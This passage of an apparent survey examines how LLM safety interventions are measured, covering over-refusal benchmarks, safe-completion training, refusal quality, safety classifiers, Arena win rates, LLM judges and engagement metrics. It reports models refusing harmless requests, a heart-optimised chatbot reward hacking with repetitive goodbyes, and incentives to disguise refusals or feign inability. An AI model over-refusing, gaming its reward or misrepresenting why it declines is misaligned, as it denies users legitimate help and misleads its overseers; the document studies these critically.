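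To find out what an intervention makes worse, you have to measure the same model before and after it. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and on 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless but risky-sounding prompts paired with helpful answers. Then they repeated the training with half the weight on the harmful examples.

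With the lower weight, the model answered 1 to 4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts on four of five over-refusal tests, and the same share on the fifth. Its safety score fell from 96% to 86% on one test and from 98% to 88% on another. A team that looked only at over-refusal would have adopted this change.

In the same study, the training updates for risky-sounding harmless prompts partly overlapped with the updates that teach the model to refuse harmful ones, so the researchers also tested a version with the overlapping part removed. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on four of the five over-refusal tests, and safety barely changed, with one score falling by a point and the other rising slightly. So a trade-off isn't inevitable, but each intervention has to be tested to find out whether it has one.

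### Which prompts, and whose

Measured over-refusal also depends on which test evaluators choose. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 3.78%. Anyone who used only XSTest would have thought Airavata less restrictive than Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of metric can also reverse a comparison between interventions. Chen, Hao and colleagues compared their method with several others, including SCANS, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs, and ACTOR, which fine-tunes a single layer. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 94.7% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with SCANS and 93.3% with ACTOR. On the hard part of OR-Bench, it answered only 40.5% with SCANS and 74.9% with ACTOR. The ranking also reversed for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. ACTOR may have done better on OR-Bench partly because its training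 data included 50 prompts from the hard part.

An average over a whole test can also hide which groups are affected most by refusals. In the audit of 21 models, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a test built around statements about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. A developer could meet a cap on average over-refusal with a model that often refuses harmless prompts about a small group, as long as it rarely refuses other harmless prompts.

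Models can also treat the same request differently depending on its wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025) wrote five paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline prompts and looked for cases where a model accepted one wording and rejected a close equivalent. Mistral 7B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen 3 8B each refused between 4.6% and 4.9% of the prompts. But the researchers classed 40.9% of those refusals as severely inconsistent for Mistral 7B, compared with 20.7% for Mistral Nemo and 0.4% for Qwen 3 8B.

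I would treat those gaps cautiously, since the inconsistency score uses each model's own word representations and probabilities, which may not be comparable between models. The basic complaint still seems right, because users who are refused and then succeed after changing one word, including those with bad intentions, learn to reword their requests.

### Replies that are neither refusals nor useful

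If developers only count refusals, they can improve the count by training a model to answer every prompt, however poorly. Chen, Hao and colleagues based their main results on an LLM judge that decided whether the model had wrongly refused. To check whether the replies were also useful, they had three master's students and GPT-5.1 grade replies to 200 harmless prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness and completeness. They counted a reply as useful compliance if it was not a refusal and scored at least 4 for both helpfulness and correctness.

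The students' results for three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | ACTOR | The researchers' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 21.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Not refused | 78.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Useful compliance | 66.5% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Mean correctness, 1 to 5 | 3.92 | 3.88 | 4.17 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, ACTOR cut refusals by 6.5 points but raised useful compliance by only 3.5, so nearly half of its apparent gain in helpfulness disappeared when someone read the answers. The researchers' own method kept 9.5 points of its 11.5-point gain. These are small differences on 200 prompts (3.5 points is seven replies). ACTOR's correctness score was slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning's, but that could easily be chance, and GPT-5.1 rated ACTOR as more correct.

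The order of the three methods did not change, which is some reassurance for people who rely on refusal counts. But a developer's decision may also depend on the size of the gain. If a developer would accept some loss of safety for a gain of six points in helpfulness but not for three, the choice between counting refusals and grading answers determines whether they accept the method.

Kim and Kumar used both kinds of measure, at different stages. They trained a small reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for exploring harmful interpretations, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. They hoped that considering harmful interpretations would help the model recognize innocent prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward was the average of a reward model's score and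 a grade from GPT-5-mini, so better answers earned more.

In an early attempt, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole reply. The reasoning became more and more harmful, this spread to harmless prompts, and graded helpfulness fell. Giving each part of the reply its own reward fixed this. But for the main comparison with other models, they went back to counting non-refusals, on XSTest and two similar tests. The final model scored 0.930 on the combined measure, against 0.892 for a version trained without the competing reward. That score doesn't show how much of the gain came from good answers, although they also report that the model kept the best performance on general tasks.

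### Grading the output instead of the decision to refuse

Counting refusals treats every prompt as either harmful, and calling for a refusal, or harmless, and calling for an answer. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that this works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous purposes. Their example is a technical question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to judge the user's intent, fully answered a neutrally worded version of the question but refused a blunter request for the same information.

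Safe-completion training instead scores what the model writes. GPT-5, trained this way, declined to give the specifications in response to the neutrally worded question, but it pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. Evaluators who count refusals would have to decide whether this response is one, and their count would leave out either the help GPT-5 gave or the specifications it withheld.

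To test the method, the team trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had a model grade the replies. Helpfulness was scored on a scale from 1 to 4: 1 for a flat refusal, 2 for safety education or general guidance, 3 for a partial answer or a concrete alternative, and 4 for a full answer.

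Safe-completions raised helpfulness slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts, and by more than a point on malicious prompts. An over-refusal rate could not have measured the larger gain, because it covers only harmless prompts. The F1 score that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used would even count a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt as a failure.

Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale itself. Replies earn credit on it for safety advice and alternatives, which safe-completion training teaches a model to provide, though someone who asked for help with a crime may not find them helpful. But the people who compared the two models without this scale also favored safe-completions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, they judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model more helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties. They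 rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model.

The automated grading averaged helpfulness only over safe replies, so that a dangerous answer would not get credit for being useful. As a result, a model can look more helpful by becoming less safe. For example, a model that gives 80 full answers, worth 4 each, and 20 flat refusals, worth 1 each, averages 3.4. If it starts answering those 20 prompts dangerously, they drop out of the calculation and the average rises to 4.0.

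This probably did not distort the main result much, because the two models in the controlled experiment were about equally safe. In the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, it would have favored o3, which gave more unsafe replies and still scored lower on helpfulness. But a team could be badly misled if it used this average as its counterweight without a firm limit on unsafe replies.

### The quality of a refusal

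Some requests call for a refusal however developers define helpfulness, but the refusal itself can be good or bad. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) drew on crisis counseling methods to design refusals for five sensitive areas: suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons, and violence. Each refusal acknowledges the person, suggests a step they can take to calm the situation or help themselves, points to outside support, and closes with encouragement.

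They tried two ways of getting Qwen 3.5 27B, an open-weight model, to respond like this: placing a long set of instructions before the conversation, and fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples whose responses came from 14 handwritten templates. An LLM judge graded refusal quality by whether the model refused, used a psychological strategy, mentioned outside help, and gave a relevant reply.

| | Original model | Long instructions | Fine-tuned model |
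|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal quality, 0 to 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |
| Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench | 13.2% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 12.4% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 63.0% | 78.5% | 15.0% |

(SORRY-Bench is a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories. The original and fine-tuned models had only a one-line instruction to be helpful.)

The long instructions are clearly the best option when the counterweight is refusal quality, but they come last when it is over-refusal, because they nearly doubled the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. The quality score could not show this increase because its prompts all came from safety datasets and responses earned points partly for refusing.

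The fine-tuned model looks even better if harm is measured on SORRY-Bench and over-refusal on XSTest. It then has no harmful compliance and the lowest over-refusal, so it Pareto-dominates both alternatives. But it refused only 15.0% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, compared with 63.0% for the original model. Its low over-refusal on XSTest seems to be largely because it refused few prompts of any kind there. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treated those unsafe prompts as outside the five areas it was trained on, and they recommend it only for specialized uses such as crisis services.

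This is a good reason to measure both harm and usability on matched prompts, as XSTest allows. Otherwise a model can refuse readily on the harm test and comply readily on the usability test, and so appear to avoid the trade-off between them.

Fine-tuning also made responses within the five areas less relevant. Relevance fell from 3.90 to 3.37 out of 5 because the model often gave a generic crisis response that didn't fit the user's situation. In some cases it mistook a victim or witness for a would-be perpetrator and urged them to reflect on their actions. A count of refusals would have recorded these responses as successes.

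### Refusals in real traffic and the cost of computing

Over-refusal tests consist of prompts that models are likely to refuse wrongly, so a model's refusal rate on them is a poor estimate of how often it refuses ordinary users. If a model refuses 10% of such prompts, and one real request in 500 resembles them, it wrongly refuses one request in 5,000. Developers with a live product can measure refusals on real traffic instead.

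*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies filters that check what users ask and what the model writes, mainly to block detailed help with weapons of mass destruction. It uses two counterweights, refusals of harmless requests and the extra computing needed to run the filters. The prototype was very hard to get past, so it succeeded on the harm metric, but it was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. A later version raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%, which the team considered viable for deployment.

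Extra refusals seriously affect a few users, while extra computing makes every request slower or more expensive, including those that would never trigger a filter. For a service with ten million requests a day, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate means 38,000 more refusals daily. Some of those refusals will be correct, so 38,000 is an upper limit on the added over-refusals.

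*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that reduces both refusals and compute. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and about one-fortieth of the compute needed by a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. A filter provides no protection if it is too expensive to run on every request, but if the researchers had measured only refusals, they would have had little reason to add the lightweight check.

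## Win rate and who does the judging

Developers use win rate to measure whether users would prefer a different model, which refusal rates and computing costs don't measure. Refusals do badly in side-by-side comparisons, but how badly depends on who judges and which prompts the comparison covers.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of win rates is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a free website where anyone can ask a question and get replies from two unnamed models. The user votes for one reply, "tie" or "both are bad", and only then learns which models replied. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its first nine months.

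Ranking models by their average win rate would be unfair, because a win over a weak opponent would count as much as a win over a strong one, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A computer then finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The Elo system for chess uses the same formula but updates the ratings after each game. Arena began with Elo and switched because Bradley-Terry gives better statistical estimates. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. To convert a win rate w against a single opponent into a rating gap, you run the formula backward:

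R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(w ÷ (1 − w))

Each model gets one rating for everything users ask. If an intervention affects only a few sensitive prompts, the rating averages its effect with thousands of votes on poems and spreadsheets.

### How users vote on refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) examines 49,938 Arena comparisons, each with one prompt and two replies. It leaves out longer conversations, in which users might rephrase a request to get past a refusal.

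Pasch sorted refusals into ethical ones, made because the request seemed harmful, illegal or inappropriate, and technical ones, which cited a limit of the system, such as having no access to the current gold price. Replies that gave both reasons counted as ethical refusals, and replies that raised a concern but still attempted the task counted as disclaimers. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the replies held back from training. The labeled replies all came from comparisons where at least one reply contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the classifier may be less accurate on refusals with unusual wording.

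| Type of reply | Share of replies | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Many of the ties probably came from comparisons where both models refused. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%.

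In *RAW*, a study of how refusals affect whether users keep chatting, Kireyev (2026) objects that these results have no causal adjustment. This seems less serious for votes than for engagement, because both replies in a comparison answer the same prompt from the same user. Pasch also ran a regression that controlled for the competing models and the length of their replies, and found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

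The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was more clearly sensitive. Pasch ran the prompts that drew ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illicit activity. These refusals won 11% and lost 43% of comparisons on flagged prompts, and won 7% and lost 55% on the others. On prompts flagged for illicit activity, they won 15% and lost 34%.

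Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. That is plausible, but these are raw rates, and the other model was probably more likely to refuse flagged prompts too. A refusal does better against another refusal than against an answer, even if users are no more accepting of it. The 51% tie rate on illicit prompts fits this explanation. Refusals of prompts flagged for violence won 5% of the time and lost 57%, which is no better than refusals of unflagged prompts.

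Win rates also varied with the wording of ethical refusals. They were 9 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, and 1.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in similarity to the user's prompt. A refusal that discusses the request therefore seems to do better than a stock apology. But the gain from length is uncertain (anywhere from about 3 to 15 points), and longer refusals may also be better in ways the study didn't measure.

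Because ethical refusals are less popular than technical ones, developers who care only about win rate might train a model to claim that it can't do something when it won't. This might not work, because the two kinds of refusal mostly respond to different prompts, but it would be dishonest even if it did. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most models still justify their refusals on ethical grounds and shift the blame onto the user.

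### What refusals cost in rating points

Suppose two models are evenly matched, and then an intervention makes one of them refuse a share s of prompts on ethical grounds. Nothing else changes. If a tie counts as half a win, Pasch's figures give an ethical refusal a score of 8% + 41% ÷ 2 = 28.5%, so the model's new win rate is

(1 − s) × 50% + s × 28.5%

If the model refuses 2% of prompts, its win rate falls to 49.6%, a loss of 3 rating points. If it refuses half, its win rate falls to 39.3%, a loss of 76 points. Leaving out ties raises these losses to 4 and 121 points. All four losses are probably underestimates, because some opponents in the data also refused, while the opponent in this example always answers.

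Both shares are realistic. Chiang and colleagues found that a moderation tool flagged 3% of requests on Arena, so an intervention might well make the model refuse 2% of prompts there. On a test set of sensitive prompts, the same intervention could make it refuse half. A team that allows a loss of up to 20 points would adopt the intervention after the first test and reject it after the second, even though the model follows the same policy in both and only the mix of prompts differs.

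On ordinary traffic, the team might not notice the loss at all. Reliably detecting a 3-point loss would take over 70,000 votes, and Chiang and colleagues had collected about 8,000 per model. As with the filter that rarely fired in early chatbot research, the average can stay nearly unchanged even if the people who were refused lost a lot.

### Length and formatting

Voters also respond to features unrelated to safety. In 2024 LMSYS, which then ran the site, tried to separate the effect of style from that of content by adding the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the Bradley-Terry calculation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena's leaderboard has shown the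 adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

These effects can easily be larger than the drop in win rate that a safety intervention causes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French arena. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning (about 18 rating points), and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds (about 27 points). If the effect of bold text is causal, a team could release a safety intervention together with a formatting change and see the win rate rise, even though the refusals alone would have lowered it by several points. The data don't show whether the effect is causal, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length, bold text and lists tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard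 to estimate.

Judges don't always prefer longer replies. In the role-play comparisons of *SocialArena* (2026), the longer reply won only 51.05% of the time. The replies were short, and the judges had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice.

Style control may raise the rating of a model that refuses tersely, because a 30-token refusal usually loses to a 300-token answer and the adjustment attributes part of that loss to length. LMSYS also mentioned words associated with refusal as a style feature that one could control for, which would remove much of the refusal penalty from the ratings. That would treat refusal as a matter of style, even though a user who needed the answer still doesn't have it.

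### The same replies with an LLM judge

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

That figure is weak evidence of agreement on refusals. The 49,938 Arena comparisons contained 2,655 ethical refusals, so at most 5.3% of comparisons included one. If a judge disagreed with people on all of those comparisons, its overall agreement would fall by only about 5 points.

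In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two models from 2024, judge the same comparisons. The last column of the table applies the calculation above to each judge, for a model that refuses half the prompts on ethical grounds.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: win / loss / tie | Score, ties as half | Technical refusals: win / loss / tie | Score, ties as half | Rating points lost |
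|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% / 51% / 41% | 28.5% | 16% / 46% / 39% | 35.5% | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 58% / 15% | 34.5% | 24% / 66% / 9% | 28.5% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 50% / 19% | 40.5% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 34.0% | 33 |

Pasch stresses that GPT-4o gave ethical refusals almost four times as many wins as users did. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o rarely declares a tie. It did so for 9% of normal answers, compared with 31% for users. Counting ties as half a win mostly corrects for this and shrinks the gap to 12 points, which is still large. For technical refusals, GPT-4o's score is close to the users' score, and Llama's is lower. The LLM judges preferred ethical refusals to technical ones, while users preferred the reverse, so the judges' leniency did not extend to refusals in general.

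With a floor of 50 rating points, this intervention would pass if GPT-4o were the judge, narrowly fail if Llama were, and fail if users were. A team that chose its judge for convenience might never learn that its choice determined the result.

Pasch calls the gap a "moderation bias" and suspects it comes from safety training, which teaches models to treat a principled refusal as good behavior. The study didn't test this explanation, and newer judges may behave differently. Pasch also declines to say whether users or the LLM judges are right, since some refusals serve purposes that a frustrated user has no reason to value. Either way, the bias can reinforce itself if developers use LLM judges to train models as well as evaluate them, because the judges would reward the next model for refusing on ethical grounds.

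### Partial compliance, as users and reward models score it

Arena votes show that people dislike refusals, but they don't compare different ways of refusing under controlled conditions. *Let Them Down Easy!* does, with 480 participants who rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. For each pair, the participant received a request and a motive for making it, then read a prewritten reply and rated it on several 7-point scales. For example, the request might be to explain how vaccines work, and the motive might be to complete an assignment as a medical student or to write a speech that falsely claims vaccines don't work.

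The table shows how far each strategy moved the ratings compared with a full answer.

| Strategy | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with reasons | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Offer of a related topic | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

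Partial compliance did roughly 60% less damage on each of these scales than a flat refusal. A team that uses user ratings as its counterweight should find partial compliance much easier to accept.

But the study defines partial compliance as a deliberately vague reply that appears cooperative and doesn't say the model is holding anything back. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reasons. The scale evidently measured how open the reply seemed, so a developer who optimized for it could end up with a model that hides its refusals. A reply that gives general information and says what it leaves out would be more honest, but the study didn't test how much of partial compliance's advantage such a reply would keep.

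Participants also made requests that looked innocent, such as asking for some classic jokes or about the benefits of a balanced diet. Flatly refusing these is absurd whatever the motive. People might mind a refusal less if they had asked for something plainly dangerous.

Reward models scored the strategies quite differently. The researchers tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge, and partial compliance often ranked lowest of the four kinds of refusal. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several models ranked flat refusal first. The models also disagreed with each other. On requests that looked harmful, two ranked the full answer first regardless of motive, while others ranked it lower. A team that measured helpfulness with one of these reward models could therefore reject the strategy its users would mind least. The low rankings may also help explain why the nine language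 models in the study seldom used partial compliance on their own.

### People who don't get a vote

In all these human comparisons, the voter is the person who made the request, or someone playing that person. A user who asks for a message to trick an elderly woman out of her savings can vote for the model that writes it, but the woman has no vote. A lower win rate may then mean only that the intervention stopped the model from writing such messages, as intended.

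Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. Asking them about ethics did little to change this. When they were asked how appropriate the reply was, considering both its helpfulness and the potential harms, the response strategy explained 21.9% of the variation in their answers and the motive explained 0.04%. This is weak evidence about real wrongdoers because the participants were role-playing and the requests were mild. Explaining how vaccines work, for example, is fairly harmless even if the listener plans to lie about them. Still, the result gives no reason to expect requesters to consider harm to third parties when they judge replies.

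A defender of win rate can reply that most refused requests have no victim, so the requester's view is the one that counts. Pasch's data give this some support. The moderation tool left 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals unflagged, and many of these were requests for lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in video games. Unflagged prompts also account for nearly four-fifths of ethical refusals' net losses (losses minus wins), so most of the penalty comes from people whose requests were not obviously dangerous.

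However, an unflagged prompt isn't necessarily harmless. Pasch acknowledges that the tool can miss subtler cases, and the study doesn't report how many of the 1,859 unflagged prompts could have hurt someone. The tool can also make the opposite mistake, such as flagging a violent scene in a novel. The 70% figure is a reasonable sign that over-refusal was common among these older models, but it doesn't measure how common it was.

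Even if the defender is right about most prompts, safety interventions exist for the rest. Refusals of prompts about illicit activity still lost more than twice as often as they won, and a team that uses the overall win rate counts those losses against the intervention. It would be better to have independent reviewers sort the prompts first, then count votes only on the harmless ones and leave the harmful ones to the harm metric. If the flags were accurate, refusing 2% of prompts would then lower the rating by a little over 2 points instead of 3. On a test set where the model refused half the prompts and all of those were harmful, the drop would shrink from 76 points to zero.

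## User reactions and retention as release criteria

A company with a live product can judge a new version by running an A/B test instead of asking people to choose between two replies. It can record how long users chat, which replies they mark with a heart or a thumbs-down, and whether they come back. These signals come from the people the product is meant for, in numbers no team of raters could match. But like Arena votes, they reflect only the views of the person making the request. Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have each published enough about how they use these signals for outsiders to follow how they chose between versions.

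### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to keep users talking. The chatbot was built on GPT-J, which is long obsolete. The team measured engagement mainly by mean conversation length (the average number of user messages per conversation) and retention at day 30.

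Irvine and colleagues note that companies usually want to raise retention, but measuring it takes a month, and each user has to stay on the same version throughout. Conversation length can be measured within hours, so Chai first tested each version on that, typically for twelve hours, and ran a retention test only if the version beat the previous best.

The training labels came from what users did, which avoided paying raters. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, which worked best, the last two replies of every conversation counted as failures and all earlier ones as successes. Another kind of label counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the retry button to get a different one. A reward model learned to predict these labels. The live chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message and sent the one the reward model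 scored highest.

According to the abstract, this made conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The 30-day experiment behind the retention figure doesn't support such a simple link. It compared three reward models with the same chatbot running without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
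| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, by 12.1%, while the model that predicted only retries raised it by 24.7%. That difference is large compared with the uncertainty in the retention figures, which is about 4.5 points either way. Chai's own screening rule would probably have excluded the retry model because it barely lengthened conversations. A team that rejects a safety intervention because it shortens conversations therefore can't assume that doing so protects retention.

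Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the team delayed replies by one second, conversations got 3.0% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6.1% shorter. A safety filter that takes a second to check each reply would probably shorten conversations by a similar amount, even if it never blocked anything.

Irvine and colleagues evaluated their chatbots on conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, none of which measures harm. Their paper cites the safety study by Xu and colleagues only as an example of scoring replies by word overlap. In the terms used earlier, Chai's acceptance rule was a weighted sum with λ = 0, so harm had no weight. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the company, compared chatbots on retention, time spent in the app and computing cost.

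When λ is zero, the labels can favor harmful replies. In the earlier example, a reply that persuades the user with chest pain to stop chatting and get help counts as a failure. The reward model can learn to penalize such replies even if nobody at the company wants it to.

### Meta's heart predictor

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious use of live signals at Meta. Meta AI chatbot users can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do this for about 0.1% of replies. The team trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart.

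They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention, defined as being active at some point between days 8 and 14 after first use. Among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for several factors, including how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images. It could not control for how much they liked the chatbot to begin with, and people who like it are presumably more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

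Even if hearts did cause retention, the effect would be tiny at the rates Meta observed. The best heart-trained model raised the share of replies with a heart from about 0.100% to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. If a 10-point increase raises the odds of retention by 8%, a 0.028-point increase would raise them by about 0.02%. The published A/B results include the change in hearts but not the change in retention, which was the reason for choosing hearts.

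P[Love] predicted hearts well. The team scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use the score to gate releases, stopping any version that would get fewer hearts before users saw it. They added that this should happen only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety, because P[Love] mainly captures a positive tone. One reply that it scored highly ended "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." The score was a poor way to distinguish factual replies from non-factual ones.

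None of those ten versions had been trained to get hearts. A score that predicts well can stop doing so once somebody optimizes for it, and the team optimized for hearts in its next experiment.

### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used separate reward models for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. The weight on P[Love] was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the "moderate" version and 0.3 for the "aggressive" one. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

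| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate, live | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but they report in their results section that both got worse. Helpfulness fell by 4% with the moderate version and 16% with the aggressive one.

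Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The gaps between scores are more informative. The helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley-Terry method, which also underlies Arena's ratings, so a gap can be converted into a win rate. If the published scores are on the model's original scale, raters would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's about 52% of the time and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. In Arena's units, the losses would be about 12 and 43 rating points. A team that allowed losses of up to 20 points would accept the moderate version and reject the aggressive one.

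The moderate version gave 14 more unsafe replies than the baseline per 1,000 adversarial test prompts, and received about 97 more hearts per million live prompts. If more than about 0.7% of live prompts were as adversarial as those in the test, and no other safeguard blocked the unsafe replies, the moderate version would add more unsafe replies than hearts. But the size of the safety test isn't given, and a difference of 1.4 percentage points could be chance.

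The moderate version's gain in hearts is also uncertain. The team calculated a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%, treating every prompt as independent. But the test assigned whole users to versions, and one enthusiastic user can leave dozens of hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and may well include zero. The aggressive version's gain is much more certain, with an interval from about 19% to 37%.

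The version that looks best depends on which metric in the table serves as the counterweight. With hearts as the counterweight and safety violations as the harm metric, the aggressive version beats the moderate one on both, with more hearts and marginally fewer violations. On false refusals, the moderate version beats the aggressive one by 0.8 points and the baseline by 1.1. The baseline scores best on helpfulness. Han and colleagues favored the moderate version, which they thought struck a healthy balance between hearts and helpfulness.

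The aggressive version also kept saying goodbye, a fault that none of the main scores would have revealed. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it answered each message with a variation of "Bye! Take care". The team also noticed phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" and called the behavior reward hacking, which means raising a score without providing what the score is supposed to measure. They saw no repetitive goodbyes from the moderate version, although its replies contained "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline's.

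P[Love] would not have revealed this problem. Its average score was 18% above the baseline for the moderate version and 33% above it for the aggressive one, so it still ranked the three versions correctly by hearts. A release gate based on that score alone would have approved the aggressive version, which scored highest. P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly accurately, but hearts had become a worse measure of reply quality.

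Chai's labels count a goodbye that ends the conversation as a failure, so they would have flagged this behavior immediately. Both versions that Meta trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would probably shorten conversations. Hearts and conversation length both measure engagement, but they reward opposite behavior at the end of a chat. A safety intervention that encourages users to take a break could look good on one measure and bad on the other.

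The acceptance rule in this experiment was a weighted sum during training, followed by a judgment about which weights gave the best result. For future work, Han and colleagues suggested optimizing for hearts only where a reply already scores high on helpfulness, which would replace part of the weighted sum with a helpfulness floor. They expected this to allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but block one in answer to a half-finished question. The change should help with pointless goodbyes but would do less for safety, because a helpfulness floor doesn't limit violations.

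### When users complain about a correct refusal

P[Love] also had a bias more directly relevant to safety interventions. It sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely leave a heart on a reply that turns them down, even when the refusal is right. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples from the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data unchanged and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

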